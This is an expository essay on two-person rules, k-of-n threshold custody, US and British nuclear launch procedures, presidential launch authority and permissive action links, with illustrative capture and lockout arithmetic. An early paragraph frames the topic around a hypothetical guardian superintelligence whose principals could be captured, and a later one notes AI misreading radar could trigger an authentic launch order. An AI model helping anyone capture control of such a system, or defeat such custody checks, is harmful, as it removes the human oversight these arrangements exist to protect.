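# Two-person rules, permissive action links and threshold custody against insider subversion

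## Why one keyholder is too few, and what several can and cannot do

Multi-party authorization requires several people to approve a sensitive act before it can go ahead. Its smallest form is the two-person rule, under which two authorized people must be present and agree. Nuclear forces apply the rule to the handling and launch of weapons. The organisations behind the internet's naming system use a larger version to guard their most important cryptographic key, and many firms that hold digital money require several signatures before moving any of it. The equipment ranges from a pair of metal keys to a number split into pieces, but the reason for requiring several people is much the same everywhere.

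A person who has sole control of a decisive power can misuse it. Even an honest keyholder is a weak point, because someone else can threaten her, lie to her about what she is approving, or force her out and take her place. She can also die or be unreachable when the institution needs her. Careful vetting lowers the chance of appointing someone dishonest, but it does little to prevent coercion and nothing to prevent a sudden death.

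The danger of relying on one keyholder grows with the power that person controls. The extreme case, so far hypothetical, is a guardian superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans that is tasked with protecting humanity and follows the authorized instructions of certain people, its principals. If it reliably obeyed them, anyone who could speak as the principals would command more power than any government has had, and the people under its protection might be unable to resist. With a single principal, one bribe or threat could be enough to gain that power. Institutions have decades of experience with shared custody of warheads and cryptographic keys, and how well it has worked there is part of the evidence for whether it could prevent this.

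### Insiders, thresholds and two ways to fail

A keyholder is a person or body that can give or withhold one approval. An insider is someone with authorized access who uses it against the institution's purpose, whether by choice, under threat or because someone has tricked them. *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* (2020), guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines insiders more broadly, as anyone with authorized access who could commit or assist a malicious act. The agency lists money, ideology, revenge, ego and coercion as motives, and warns that an insider can hold a position at any level. Bad intent is not necessary, and *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, includes people who do harm "wittingly or unwittingly".

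Insiders have some mix of access, authority and knowledge that outsiders lack, and one of these alone may be enough. The IAEA gives the example of a headquarters manager who can rarely enter a facility but could use their authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order. An insider can also wait for a convenient moment, such as a maintenance shutdown, or spread a theft over many removals, each too small for the instruments to measure.

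The two-person rule defends against an insider who works alone. According to *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018), the US Air Force's version is meant to prevent anyone working alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon or doing anything to it without permission. In the silos of the American Titan II missile, the two launch switches were too far apart for one person to turn both at once. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes forms used in other countries, such as codes in two halves, a second official who must verify the order, and separate chains of command for launchers and warheads. All these forms are vulnerable to collusion, which the IAEA defines as cooperation for an illegal or malicious purpose, either with another insider or with someone outside.

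The general case is a k-of-n threshold, in which any k of the n keyholders must act together for an action to go through. A rule that names two particular officers is 2-of-2, and a rule that accepts any two from a pool of ten is 2-of-10. For cryptographic keys, Shamir's secret sharing achieves this with mathematics alone. A threshold arrangement can fail in two opposite ways. In a capture, one party controls enough keyholders to act without proper authority. In a lockout, too few keyholders can act to carry out a legitimate order.

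The effect of a threshold depends on whether it divides the legal authority to use nuclear weapons or the physical ability to use them, a distinction Lewis and Tertrais draw. Several nuclear-armed states leave the authority with one leader and divide only the ability, further down the chain of command. This makes it more likely that weapons will be used only on the leader's order. It is a much weaker check on the leader's own orders, because it depends on subordinates refusing them, and Lewis and Tertrais expect that subordinates would obey in the vast majority of cases.

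### The always/never dilemma

Guarding against capture tends to make lockout more likely, and vice versa. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the nuclear version of this conflict the always/never dilemma, because a nuclear weapon should always work when the proper authority orders its use and never work otherwise.

*On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017) set out both the "always" and "never" halves for the US Senate. The "always" half follows from deterrence. If an adversary believes that a clever first strike could leave the American arsenal unusable, it has a strong incentive to strike early in any crisis, so a system that is too easily disabled can itself bring on a war. The United States therefore spends enormous sums on communications meant to survive an attack. The "never" half follows from the damage that even one unauthorized or accidental detonation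 could do, including the escalation it might start. Safeguards against this include authentication of orders, coded locks on some weapons, and sensors that keep a warhead from detonating unless it has gone through the exact sequence of spin, altitude change and other conditions expected in an intended use.

A measure that helps with one half of the problem can undo the other. If a government gives field commanders advance permission to fire, its arsenal becomes much harder to disable with one blow, but more people are in a position to fire without orders or because they have misread a confused battle. Feaver sees no single best balance, because the right one shifts with technology and with a country's adversaries. He warned the senators against ever treating the problem as solved.

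The same conflict occurs in ordinary computer systems. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a control that requires two people to approve certain privileged commands. The control comes with a caution that organisations should consider the risk of waiting for a second approval when public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

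### The arithmetic of k-of-n

A simple model shows how the two risks move. Suppose that over some fixed period each of n keyholders turns corrupt with probability p, and that one keyholder's corruption has no bearing on another's. Capture happens when at least k of them are corrupt. The number of corrupt keyholders follows the binomial distribution, which gives

P(capture) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from k to n.

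C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i keyholders out of n. The term pⁱ is the chance that all of those i are corrupt, and (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ is the chance that the rest are honest. For lockout, let each keyholder be unavailable with probability q. A legitimate order fails once n − k + 1 keyholders are missing, because fewer than k then remain:

P(lockout) = Σ C(n, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from n − k + 1 to n.

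Now let p and q both be 5%, and treat corruption and absence separately. For 3-of-5, the chance of exactly three corrupt keyholders is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. The chance of four or five adds another 0.003%, for a total of about 0.12%. The table gives results for several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Capture | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 5% | 5% |
| 1-of-2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
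| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Requiring a second keyholder's consent cuts the risk of capture by a factor of twenty but nearly doubles the risk of lockout, which is a simple case of the always/never dilemma. Requiring consent from all five of five keyholders makes capture almost impossible, but the arrangement then fails more than one time in five when someone legitimately needs it.

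Compared with a single keyholder, a 3-of-5 scheme reduces the risks of capture and blockage by a factor of more than forty each. Capturing it takes three corrupt keyholders and blocking it takes three absent ones, and with these inputs three simultaneous failures are rare. An institution that can find more keyholders, and raises the threshold along with their number, can therefore reduce both risks together instead of trading one for the other, which is the best argument for thresholds over a plain pair of keys.

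The inputs are illustrative, and the 5% isn't based on records of real keyholders. The length of the period also matters, since a risk of 0.12% a year is small over a decade but adds up over centuries. The model slightly overstates the risk by assuming that all corrupt keyholders work for the same party. Three people paid by three rival governments may well refuse to cooperate.

### When keyholders fail together

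The model's low risk of capture for 3-of-5 depends heavily on the assumption that keyholders are corrupted independently. If there is also a 1% chance that a single event corrupts all five in the same period, and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012, or about 1.1%. That is nearly ten times the earlier figure, and the shared event accounts for about nine-tenths of it.

Adding keyholders hardly helps at this point. If keyholders are compromised independently, a 5-of-9 arrangement has a capture risk of about 0.003%, some 35 times lower than 3-of-5. But with the same 1% chance of an event that compromises all nine, its total risk is still 1.0%.

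An event of this kind is a common-cause failure. It could be a coup, a flaw in software that all the keyholders run, or pressure from an employer who can dismiss them all. Lockout can also have a common cause, such as a fire in a building where three of the five keep their keys. The 1% is as illustrative as the 5%, but the conclusion does not depend on the exact number. Once the independent risk is small, the safety of the arrangement depends on what the keyholders have in common, so a designer with money to spend should usually make the keyholders more different from one another before appointing more of them.

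After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra security forces can backfire and increase the risks they are meant to reduce. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) lists common-mode problems, also called common-cause failures, first in its summary of his reasons. Each new guard is also one more person who might be working for the attackers. Adding keyholders carries the same risk. If each of five keyholders has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 22.6%.

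Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards, unlike spare parts, affect one another's performance. He added that this does not settle whether a site should hire more guards, which Sagan had not claimed either, and that a larger force improves security in some ways. If one guard defects to a group of three attackers, a force of five is in serious trouble, but a force of twenty should be little affected. A larger force also has enough people to run a two-person rule (Russia's nuclear weapons guards, he noted, work under a three-man rule). The purpose of a threshold is to tolerate one corrupt member, so this reply seems right for keyholders, though incomplete.

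Bunn strengthens the warning by noting that hurried recruitment can mean shallower background checks, so that p rises with n. If going from five keyholders to nine doubles each one's chance of corruption to 10%, the independent capture risk of 5-of-9 is about 0.09%, against 0.12% for the original 3-of-5, and nearly all the benefit of the four extra people is lost. It is hard to say how strong such effects are in practice. Bunn pointed out that nobody had public data on this for guards, and he showed that the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. In one of Sagan's models, each added guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness, and a force of six is worthless. When Bunn instead had each added guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.95, the force rapidly approached 100% effectiveness as it grew.

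### What the formula takes for granted

The binomial figures hold only if keyholders fail independently, understand what they are approving, and operate a lock that nobody can get round.

Keyholders can lose their independence without any outside event if one recruits another. Suppose that under a 2-of-2 rule each partner turns corrupt on his own initiative with probability p, and a corrupt partner wins over an honest one half the time. The chance that both end up corrupt is p² + 2p(1 − p) × ½ = p, the same as for a single keyholder. At that rate of persuasion, the second keyholder adds no protection against capture, whatever the value of p. This is why the IAEA regards the two-person rule as effective only while the partners have not grown complacent, for example through long friendship, and advises managers to rotate the pairs. NIST suggests rotation for the same reason.

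Official guidance makes understanding part of the two-person rule. NIST's glossary defines *two-person control* as requiring two people who can each detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task at hand. For nuclear material, the IAEA calls for both people to be trained and to have an unobstructed view of the material and of each other. An approval from someone who cannot tell a proper order from an improper one adds no judgement. In the worst case, a single deceiver collects all k approvals from honest people, yet the formula gives a capture risk of zero because p is zero.

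Feaver distinguishes the hardware of nuclear command, including its locks, from the rules for using it and the people who apply them. Official reviews found some faulty hardware, but more often they found problems with the rules and the people. Units had worked out their own ways around cumbersome controls, and higher authorities did not properly understand the results. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to get around them.

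Some bypasses are deliberate. NIST allows for access controls to be overridden when human life or an organisation's critical work is threatened, provided the system keeps an audit record of the override's use. An override is a sensible precaution against lockout, but it needs its own threshold. If one administrator can use it alone, and is corrupt with the same 5% probability as everyone else, the capture risk of a 3-of-5 arrangement rises from 0.12% to 5.1%, slightly worse than the 5% risk with a single keyholder and no override.

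## The two-person rule in nuclear launch, and where it stops

The strategist Fred Iklé recalled that before 1957 American nuclear weapons had no safety locks and a lone airman might sometimes have access to one. He studied the problem at RAND, then an Air Force think tank. Wellerstein (2018), in *Ikle (RAND), "On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation"*, dates Iklé's memorandum to 15 October 1958 and says it proposed locks on the weapons themselves and more sensors to keep a warhead from firing outside an authorized use. The Isegoria blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (2005) reprints Iklé's later recollection that he also recommended a two-person rule, with two people always in charge of critical controls, and that General Curtis LeMay ordered every one of his recommendations into effect.

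The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental* also dates the start of the American rule to the late 1950s, so the period is fairly certain. Iklé's role is less certain, because the story that LeMay acted quickly on his advice comes from Iklé himself.

### What the Air Force requires of a pair

The U.S. *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) calls the service's version of the two-person rule the two-person concept. It covers nuclear weapons, the systems that carry them, and parts the service classes as critical components. An area where someone could tamper with any of these is a no-lone zone, which nobody may occupy alone. Units mark the zones at internal entrances but may not put up signs outside, presumably because a sign would guide an intruder.

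Both members of a team must understand the work. A commander authorizes them, and a supervisor verifies that each is certified under a personnel reliability programme, has completed training, is assigned to the task, knows its safety and security requirements, and can detect a wrong act promptly. The U.S. Air Force's 2013 instruction had the same five requirements. A team member who notices an error or an unauthorized act must take "immediate, positive steps to prevent or stop" it and then report it.

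A violation occurs once a lone person in the zone has had the opportunity to tamper, whether or not they touched anything. The Air Force does let a third person use a lavatory inside the zone if at least two qualified people remain and the lavatory gives no access to the weapon. It also lets team members briefly lose sight of each other where constant observation would be unsafe or physically impossible.

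Other provisions restrict who may be paired. Two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team, and the guard at the entrance cannot count as the partner of someone inside. The U.S. Air Force's *Unauthorized Launch, Threat Mitigation, and Launch Action Studies* (2019) sets up studies of the service's own weapon systems to find ways someone could launch without authority. These studies give insiders dangerous knowledge, so the safety rules for missile crews require both crew members to stay awake while a squadron commander who has had access to the studies is visiting the launch centre.

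The two-person rule has a gap when a single-seat aircraft carries nuclear weapons. Someone with interim certification may not pilot such an aircraft, which implies that a fully certified pilot may fly one alone. During that flight, the Air Force has to rely on its screening of the pilot and on a coded lock inside the weapon.

### From the order to the launch

The Minuteman III is America's land-based nuclear missile. After the Air Force demonstrated the launch sequence to journalists, Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that Minuteman III crews work in pairs on 24-hour shifts, about 60 feet underground. Each squadron has fifty missiles and five launch control centres. Much of the launch procedure is secret, and some public accounts describe the older Minuteman II, but the main steps are clear.

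When a coded message arrives, the two officers compare its code with a sealed authenticator, a packet holding the matching code. They keep the packet in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) require both officers to authenticate the order before an enabling or launch command. One officer may sleep during a quiet shift, but both must be awake whenever the authenticator container is unlocked with authenticators present, or when the crew has opened the cards used to translate codes.

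Next the crew enables the missiles, a step that an officer in charge of codes likened to cocking a pistol, as Wiese reports in *The myth of the big red button*. The crew needs codes from outside the launch centre. Under the safety rules, no individual or courier team may handle a combination of codes that would reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon.

The officers then turn their keys. On the Minuteman II, the two keys were 12 feet apart, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. Wiese describes the later arrangement as one key and three "cooperative launch switches", which the crew must turn at the same moment.

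When a crew turns its keys successfully, it sends only a vote to launch. Launching the missiles normally takes votes from two separate crews, so at least four people in two places must act. Crews in other launch centres can see a vote and send a command to inhibit the launch, and any crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must immediately start sending inhibit commands. At least two centres must be able to monitor and inhibit each silo. If one centre could launch a missile and no other could stop it, maintenance teams must physically lock that missile in a safe position.

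The safety rules suggest that one crew's launch command could eventually take effect if no other centre inhibits it, although it is often said, including by Wiese's officer, that one crew cannot launch alone. The rules set a "one-vote timer" at a minimum of 30 minutes to give the other centres time to recognize and inhibit a single launch command. They would not need that time if an unopposed vote could never take effect. The likely purpose of allowing a single vote to take effect is to let one surviving centre retaliate after an attack has destroyed the others. In peacetime, a rogue crew would have to go unnoticed or unopposed for at least half an hour.

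When only one centre can still monitor and inhibit, its control panel normally holds only the inhibit code, so its crew can stop a launch but cannot start one. At high alert, headquarters can allow panels with launch codes into that centre, but two full crews must then serve there together and both must authenticate the order. The Air Force thus still requires four officers, though they are no longer split between two sites. Sharing a room lets them watch one another, but it also means a single attacker or persuasive colleague can reach all four.

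The system also guards against crews that block an authorized launch. Several launch centres can override one that tries to do so, and an aircraft with its own launch equipment can take over if the underground crews are dead or compromised. While the ground crews are in control, they use a hold-off timer to keep the aircraft from taking control, and they must not let the timer run to zero without authorization.

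A missile submarine has no neighbouring crew to cast a second vote. The commanding officer and the executive officer must both agree that the order is valid, and a third officer, in charge of weapons, must also confirm the launch. The keys are divided among senior members of the crew, and some are in safes that nobody aboard can open until the combination arrives with the launch order. A crew that conspired to fire without orders would therefore still need the combination from shore or have to break into the safes.

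Minuteman relies more on detection than a submarine does, because other crews can see an improper vote and cancel it. They can't monitor a submarine on patrol, so the main obstacle to an improper launch has to come before the crew gets its keys. The submarine therefore depends more on a message getting through, and a country that lost its means of sending one would be unable to launch the missiles even though they were intact.

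### One person at the top

All of these checks establish that an order is authentic, but they don't test whether the president has good reasons for it. In its account of nuclear authority under Truman, *The President and the Bomb* (Wellerstein 2016) defines the president's authority as unilateral, meaning that an order needs no one else's consent on policy and no one else has a formal veto. It argues that the system's designers meant to guarantee that the president could act, rather than to stop a president from starting a nuclear war. As Wellerstein understands it, the secretary of defense turns the president's decision into a military order, but this is a practical step, and the president can dismiss the secretary.

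The president's sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons began as a limit on the generals. In 1945 Henry Stimson, the civilian secretary of war, insisted on a veto over the targets for the atomic bomb, against the wishes of General Leslie Groves. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman forbade further atomic attacks without his explicit permission. In 1948 he told the head of the Atomic Energy Commission that the bomb was not a military weapon, since it would kill women, children and unarmed people. Truman was concerned with who should hold political responsibility for such a weapon. The argument that a president must be able to decide quickly whether to retaliate became prominent only later.

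Anyone below the president could still refuse, but the Air Force tries to select people who won't. According to Wiese, its reliability programme weeds out both people who might launch without an order and people less likely to turn their keys when ordered. US Strategic Command, which would direct the strike, tracks the probability that crews will receive a valid message and do everything needed to commit a weapon, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. A refusal would presumably count as a failure on that measure.

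A rough calculation shows how little scattered refusals would achieve. Suppose that each of the ten officers on duty in a squadron's five launch centres has an independent 30% chance of refusing. The chance that both officers in a centre turn their keys is then 0.7², or 49%. A launch needs votes from only two centres, and the chance that at least two of the five crews vote is about 80%. The calculation leaves out inhibit commands from the refusers, which other centres might override, and the 30% is surely far higher than the Air Force would tolerate. Refusal could reliably stop a launch only if it were widespread or came from someone the order had to pass through.

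### Hering, Schlesinger and Milley

Three episodes from the past half-century bear on whether such a person exists.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president". The Air Force discharged him in 1975. Wellerstein argues that the deterrent is credible only if the president's will is treated as final, so an officer who questions it puts the whole system in doubt. This explains the Air Force's reaction but does not answer Hering's question.

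There is weaker evidence that in August 1974, in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency, Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger told the military not to act on White House orders, especially nuclear ones, unless he or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had cleared them. Wellerstein called the story historically unsubstantiated and thought such an instruction would have been unconstitutional. A reader replied with Schlesinger's *New York Times* obituary, which states that he confirmed the story years later, and noted that versions differ on whether commanders were to ignore unusual orders or only report them. Schlesinger's confirmation is evidence, but it is a later recollection and doesn't show whether commanders would have obeyed him over the president.

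On 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd stormed the US Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi telephoned General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with her fears about President Trump and nuclear weapons. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that Milley then gathered senior officers from the Pentagon's command centre, told them that he was part of the launch procedure, and had each of them confirm that they understood. In Senate testimony that September, Milley confirmed the call and a meeting to review procedures, but denied trying to insert himself into the chain of command. He said that the chairman is in the chain of communication, as the president's military adviser.

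The evidence therefore establishes that Milley reviewed the procedures with his staff because of the call, but how far he meant to slow or obstruct an order is a matter of interpretation. As an adviser, he could legally insist on being heard but had no power to withhold approval. If Schlesinger or Milley did create a second key, it was improvised and would have worked only if other officers had accepted it in a crisis.

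### One signature or two

Supporters of sole authority argue first that launch decisions must be fast. The National Security Archive (2019) traces the Air Force's wish for missiles it could launch within minutes to the late 1950s. A Minuteman II crew needed less than five minutes to launch, and a missile crosses between continents in about half an hour. Warning, advice and decision must fit into the rest of that half hour, and an attack on Washington might kill the second signatory before they could approve a launch. Supporters also worry about deterrence because, as Wellerstein points out, two people might disagree or be unable to act, and an enemy who knew this could doubt that retaliation would follow. Finally, they argue that giving a general a veto would weaken civilian control, because the general would share in a political decision without answering to voters as an elected president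 does.

The need for speed is a strong argument for sole presidential authority over retaliation during an attack, but a much weaker one for a first strike, where the president usually chooses the moment. Wellerstein raises an exception, in which a president learns of something that will soon make any response impossible. This is conceivable, but it is a narrow basis for sole authority in every other case.

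Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that potential adversaries see states that make nuclear decisions collectively as less credible than states with a single decision-maker. They note that NATO requires consensus for collective use of nuclear weapons, while its nuclear members can still act alone. No adversary has fully tested any of these arrangements, so the finding is modest, but it shifts some of the burden of proof onto those who claim that requiring a second person's approval would undermine deterrence.

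The risk of lockout depends on how the rule is written. This example uses the illustrative 5% chances of corruption and of absence given earlier for keyholders, and ignores presidential succession. If the president needs the agreement of one named official, the rule is an ordinary 2-of-2, with a 0.25% risk of capture and a 9.75% risk of lockout. If either of two officials can give the second approval, capture requires a corrupt president and at least one corrupt official, a probability of 0.05 × 0.0975, or about 0.49%. Lockout then occurs only if the president or both officials are absent, a risk of about 5.2%, compared with 5% for the president alone. Adding one alternate official therefore removes most of the added risk of lockout and keeps most of the protection against capture.

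These figures assume that the signatories are independent. Given some time to prepare, a president can defeat the requirement by dismissing the secretary of defense and appointing a more compliant one. The president can't dismiss the vice president or the speaker of the House, so either would be a better second signatory in this respect, though they may still share the president's party, information or fears.

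Proposals for change differ in how much of this they take on:

- Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey first introduced a bill in 2016 to bar a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. It leaves retaliation to the president alone.
- The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed in 2018 that the secretary of defense certify a first-use order as authentic and the attorney general certify it as legal. The president appoints both.
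- Representative Jimmy Panetta and about thirty other House Democrats wrote to President Biden in February 2021, asking him to give up sole authority. One option in their letter was to require the agreement of the vice president and the speaker.
- Lewis and Tertrais would require the president, if time permits, to consult the vice president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, without giving any of them a veto.

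Lieu and Markey have reintroduced their bill in later Congresses, but it has not become law, and the president still holds sole launch authority. Part of the difficulty is constitutional. Wellerstein doubts that Congress could easily restrict a power that presidents claim as commander in chief, although the Constitution also lets Congress make rules for the armed forces. He suggests that a working check might have to be built into the technology, so that the system rejects any order without both approvals. Lewis and Tertrais are unpersuaded by attempts to give Congress a share in the decision. Their consultation rule would be easier to adopt and might help a president who was misinformed or panicking, but it would do little to stop one determined to launch.

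### British practice

In Britain only the prime minister can authorize a nuclear launch, so the formal rule is much like the American one. Lewis and Tertrais group Britain with other parliamentary systems, where people expect the decision to be collective even if the prime minister could legally make it alone. Cabinet colleagues can also remove a prime minister more easily than Congress can remove a president, but probably not in the minutes before a launch.

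British nuclear weapons are all on submarines, where two people must authenticate each stage of an order. The captain can fire only after opening safes with keys that two other officers hold. The main difference from American practice is a precaution against lockout. Each new prime minister writes identical letters telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay aboard the boats, and the navy destroys them unopened when the prime minister leaves office. Britain thus accepts that its last nuclear decision might rest on instructions from a dead prime minister and on a captain's judgement that the conditions for opening the letter have been met.

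### Artificial intelligence in the chain

Recent policy on AI in nuclear command aims to keep people in the process. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorization act passed the next month made it policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions.

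These commitments rule out a machine that orders a strike by itself, but they don't require more than one person to agree, so a president acting alone would satisfy all of them. Software could also affect the decision without any access to launch controls. If an AI system misread radar data and reported an attack that was not happening, the president could issue an authentic order, and every crew that checked it would find it valid.

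## Permissive action links: locks inside the weapon

A two-person rule protects a weapon only while the people around it follow the rule. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into the weapon that prevents anyone without the right code from arming it, even someone alone with the weapon. The United States developed PALs in the early 1960s because it had placed nuclear weapons where its own officers no longer clearly controlled them.

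### The sentry on the runway

By 1960 several allied air forces in Europe kept aircraft on alert, loaded with American nuclear bombs. The law required the bombs to stay in American custody. In November and December of that year, members of Congress and weapons scientists toured NATO bases to see what custody meant in practice. They found fully operational weapons on aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. One sentry at a German airfield told the visitors he would shoot a pilot who suddenly decided to take off, and Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

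The details of that story are hazy, but official papers support the general picture. In a letter for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961), Representative Chet Holifield told President Kennedy that the group had visited more than fifteen installations in eight countries, and called the custody system "fictional". At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), he explained that the group had worried most about countries with unstable governments, where rebels might seize the weapons in a "Colonel's Revolt". Agnew had suggested an electronic lock whose master control would stay in American hands.

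### Kennedy's order

Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The order covered every nuclear weapon sent to NATO commands, for American as well as allied forces. Attached to it was a memorandum by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, who listed four things a lock might achieve, each technically harder than the one before:

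- stop a single deranged person;
- satisfy the legal and political requirements of American control;
- prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
- make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought that existing measures partly met the first goal. The fourth could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He set out five programmes. The smallest covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the largest, which extended to American carrier aircraft in European waters and was expected to be completed in August 1964.

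Custody by allies was the first motive for the locks, but not the only one. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied PALs for many years, argued in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that they were meant to deal with physical capture, whether by an ally or an invading army, and had nothing to do with America's own launch officers. He seems right about the priority, but Wiesner's list includes American forces and begins with the lone psychotic. In lecture slides from the same year, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), Bellovin also counted rogue or pressured American troops among the threats, though he identified allies as the original motivation.

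The armed forces resisted. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the committee that a hurried device could in effect disarm American units if an explosion destroyed the headquarters holding the code. He had reason to worry about communications, since the 1960 group had found one base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. According to *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025), senior generals also considered Kennedy young and inexperienced and took the order as a sign that he distrusted them. Holifield was still calling the device a "Prescribed Action Link" in 1962, but officials settled on "permissive" as a concession because it sounded less restrictive.

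According to Bellovin, PALs won the generals over because the locks let them place weapons close to the front line without handing usable bombs to any Soviet force that overran them. This complicates the case for PALs as a safety measure, because a lock makes each weapon less dangerous if the wrong people get it but also encourages a government to put more weapons within their reach. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) makes a similar point about the freedom PALs gave the United States to deploy weapons abroad.

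Wiesner had also left open the question of who would hold the numbers. He wrote that any level of command could hold them, including, if necessary, the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the readiness and the degree of control that existed before the locks.

### From combination locks to twelve-digit codes

The Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes coded switches as "electro-mechanical supplements to the administrative controls" on nuclear weapons, so the locks were an addition to guards and procedures. Accounts of their development come from declassified papers and outside research, and differ on some details.

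| Lock | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits at first, later 4 or 5 | Blocks access to something needed for arming; some versions let two people hold half the code each |
| Category A | 4 digits | Electromechanical switch for missiles; the crew enters the code with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; allows code entry from the cockpit, relocking and a change of code; later models limit wrong tries |
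| Category C | 6 digits | Limits wrong tries; possibly just a late form of category B |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepts several codes, for different groups of weapons, for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to category D, with a longer code |

A four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities. Elliott notes that the first electromechanical locks allowed unlimited attempts, which was tolerable if an officer was trying codes with colleagues nearby, but not if a thief was alone with the weapon. At an assumed ten seconds per attempt, a thief could try every four-digit code in about 28 hours. Trying every six-digit code would take 116 days, and every twelve-digit code more than 300,000 years.

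Limiting the number of tries protects a lock better than making the code slightly longer. If the lock shuts down after ten wrong codes (an illustrative number), a guesser has one chance in 1,000 of finding a four-digit code and one in 100,000 of finding a six-digit code, however quickly he works.

Some mechanical locks were made for split knowledge, in which two people each know half of the code so that neither can open the lock alone. But someone who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left, and at ten seconds a try he could test them all in 17 minutes. Split knowledge on such a lock therefore still depends on somebody watching. Secret sharing, a mathematical way to split cryptographic keys, avoids this problem because one share alone reveals nothing about the key.

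The later features include rekeying, which lets custodians replace a code that may have leaked or that is known to an officer who has left. They also include group codes, which let a headquarters release some weapons while the rest stay locked. If every weapon used the same code, an order to use one would give its recipients the means to unlock the whole stockpile.

### Why a weapon disables itself

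A thief can defeat a lock by finding the code or by bypassing it. The earliest PALs were attached to a weapon's circuitry, and designers recognized that a skilled person could bypass them, so they placed later ones deep inside the weapon. This makes a bypass slower, but no barrier can hold forever against someone with tools and time, and a thief who has carried a weapon away may have months.

From 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory worked on a weapon that would become useless if anyone tampered with it, after giving up on an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and designers later built the feature into weapons with category D and F locks. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables such a weapon until the factory rebuilds it, though a thief would still have the nuclear material.

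This design creates a new kind of lockout, because a fault or a clumsy technician might ruin a weapon that its owners need. A country with thousands of warheads can tolerate losing one this way, but the design would be much harder to accept for something that exists in a single copy.

The existence of these features is public, but their mechanisms remain secret. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists coded locks, "command disablement" (which lets operators deliberately disable critical parts), and active protection systems that may detect tampering and then disable critical parts. Elliott repeats some speculation about violent disablement but says he cannot substantiate it. The claim that modern locks use cryptography is well supported, but where in the weapon they use it is inferred, largely from code lengths and the known use of microprocessors. After years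 of library work and requests for documents, Bellovin concluded in his slides that "I still don't know anything definite on how PALs work".

The strength of the locks is also uncertain. In 1987, Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported a belief that even someone with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate one of the newer weapons without the code. The Department of Defense claims only, in its manual, that a PAL is meant to "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. No public test can settle the matter, so it is safer to assume that a PAL merely delays an attacker, which helps only if someone is coming to recover the weapon.

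PALs are separate from the devices that guard against accidents, such as sensors that detect the motions of a real flight. Many weapons also need an electrical signal showing that a human intends to arm them. The designers chose a pattern for this signal that a fire or a crash would almost never produce by chance. The signal is not designed to stop a thief and would not do so. According to Bellovin, its pattern is not even classified.

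### Two decades of partial adoption

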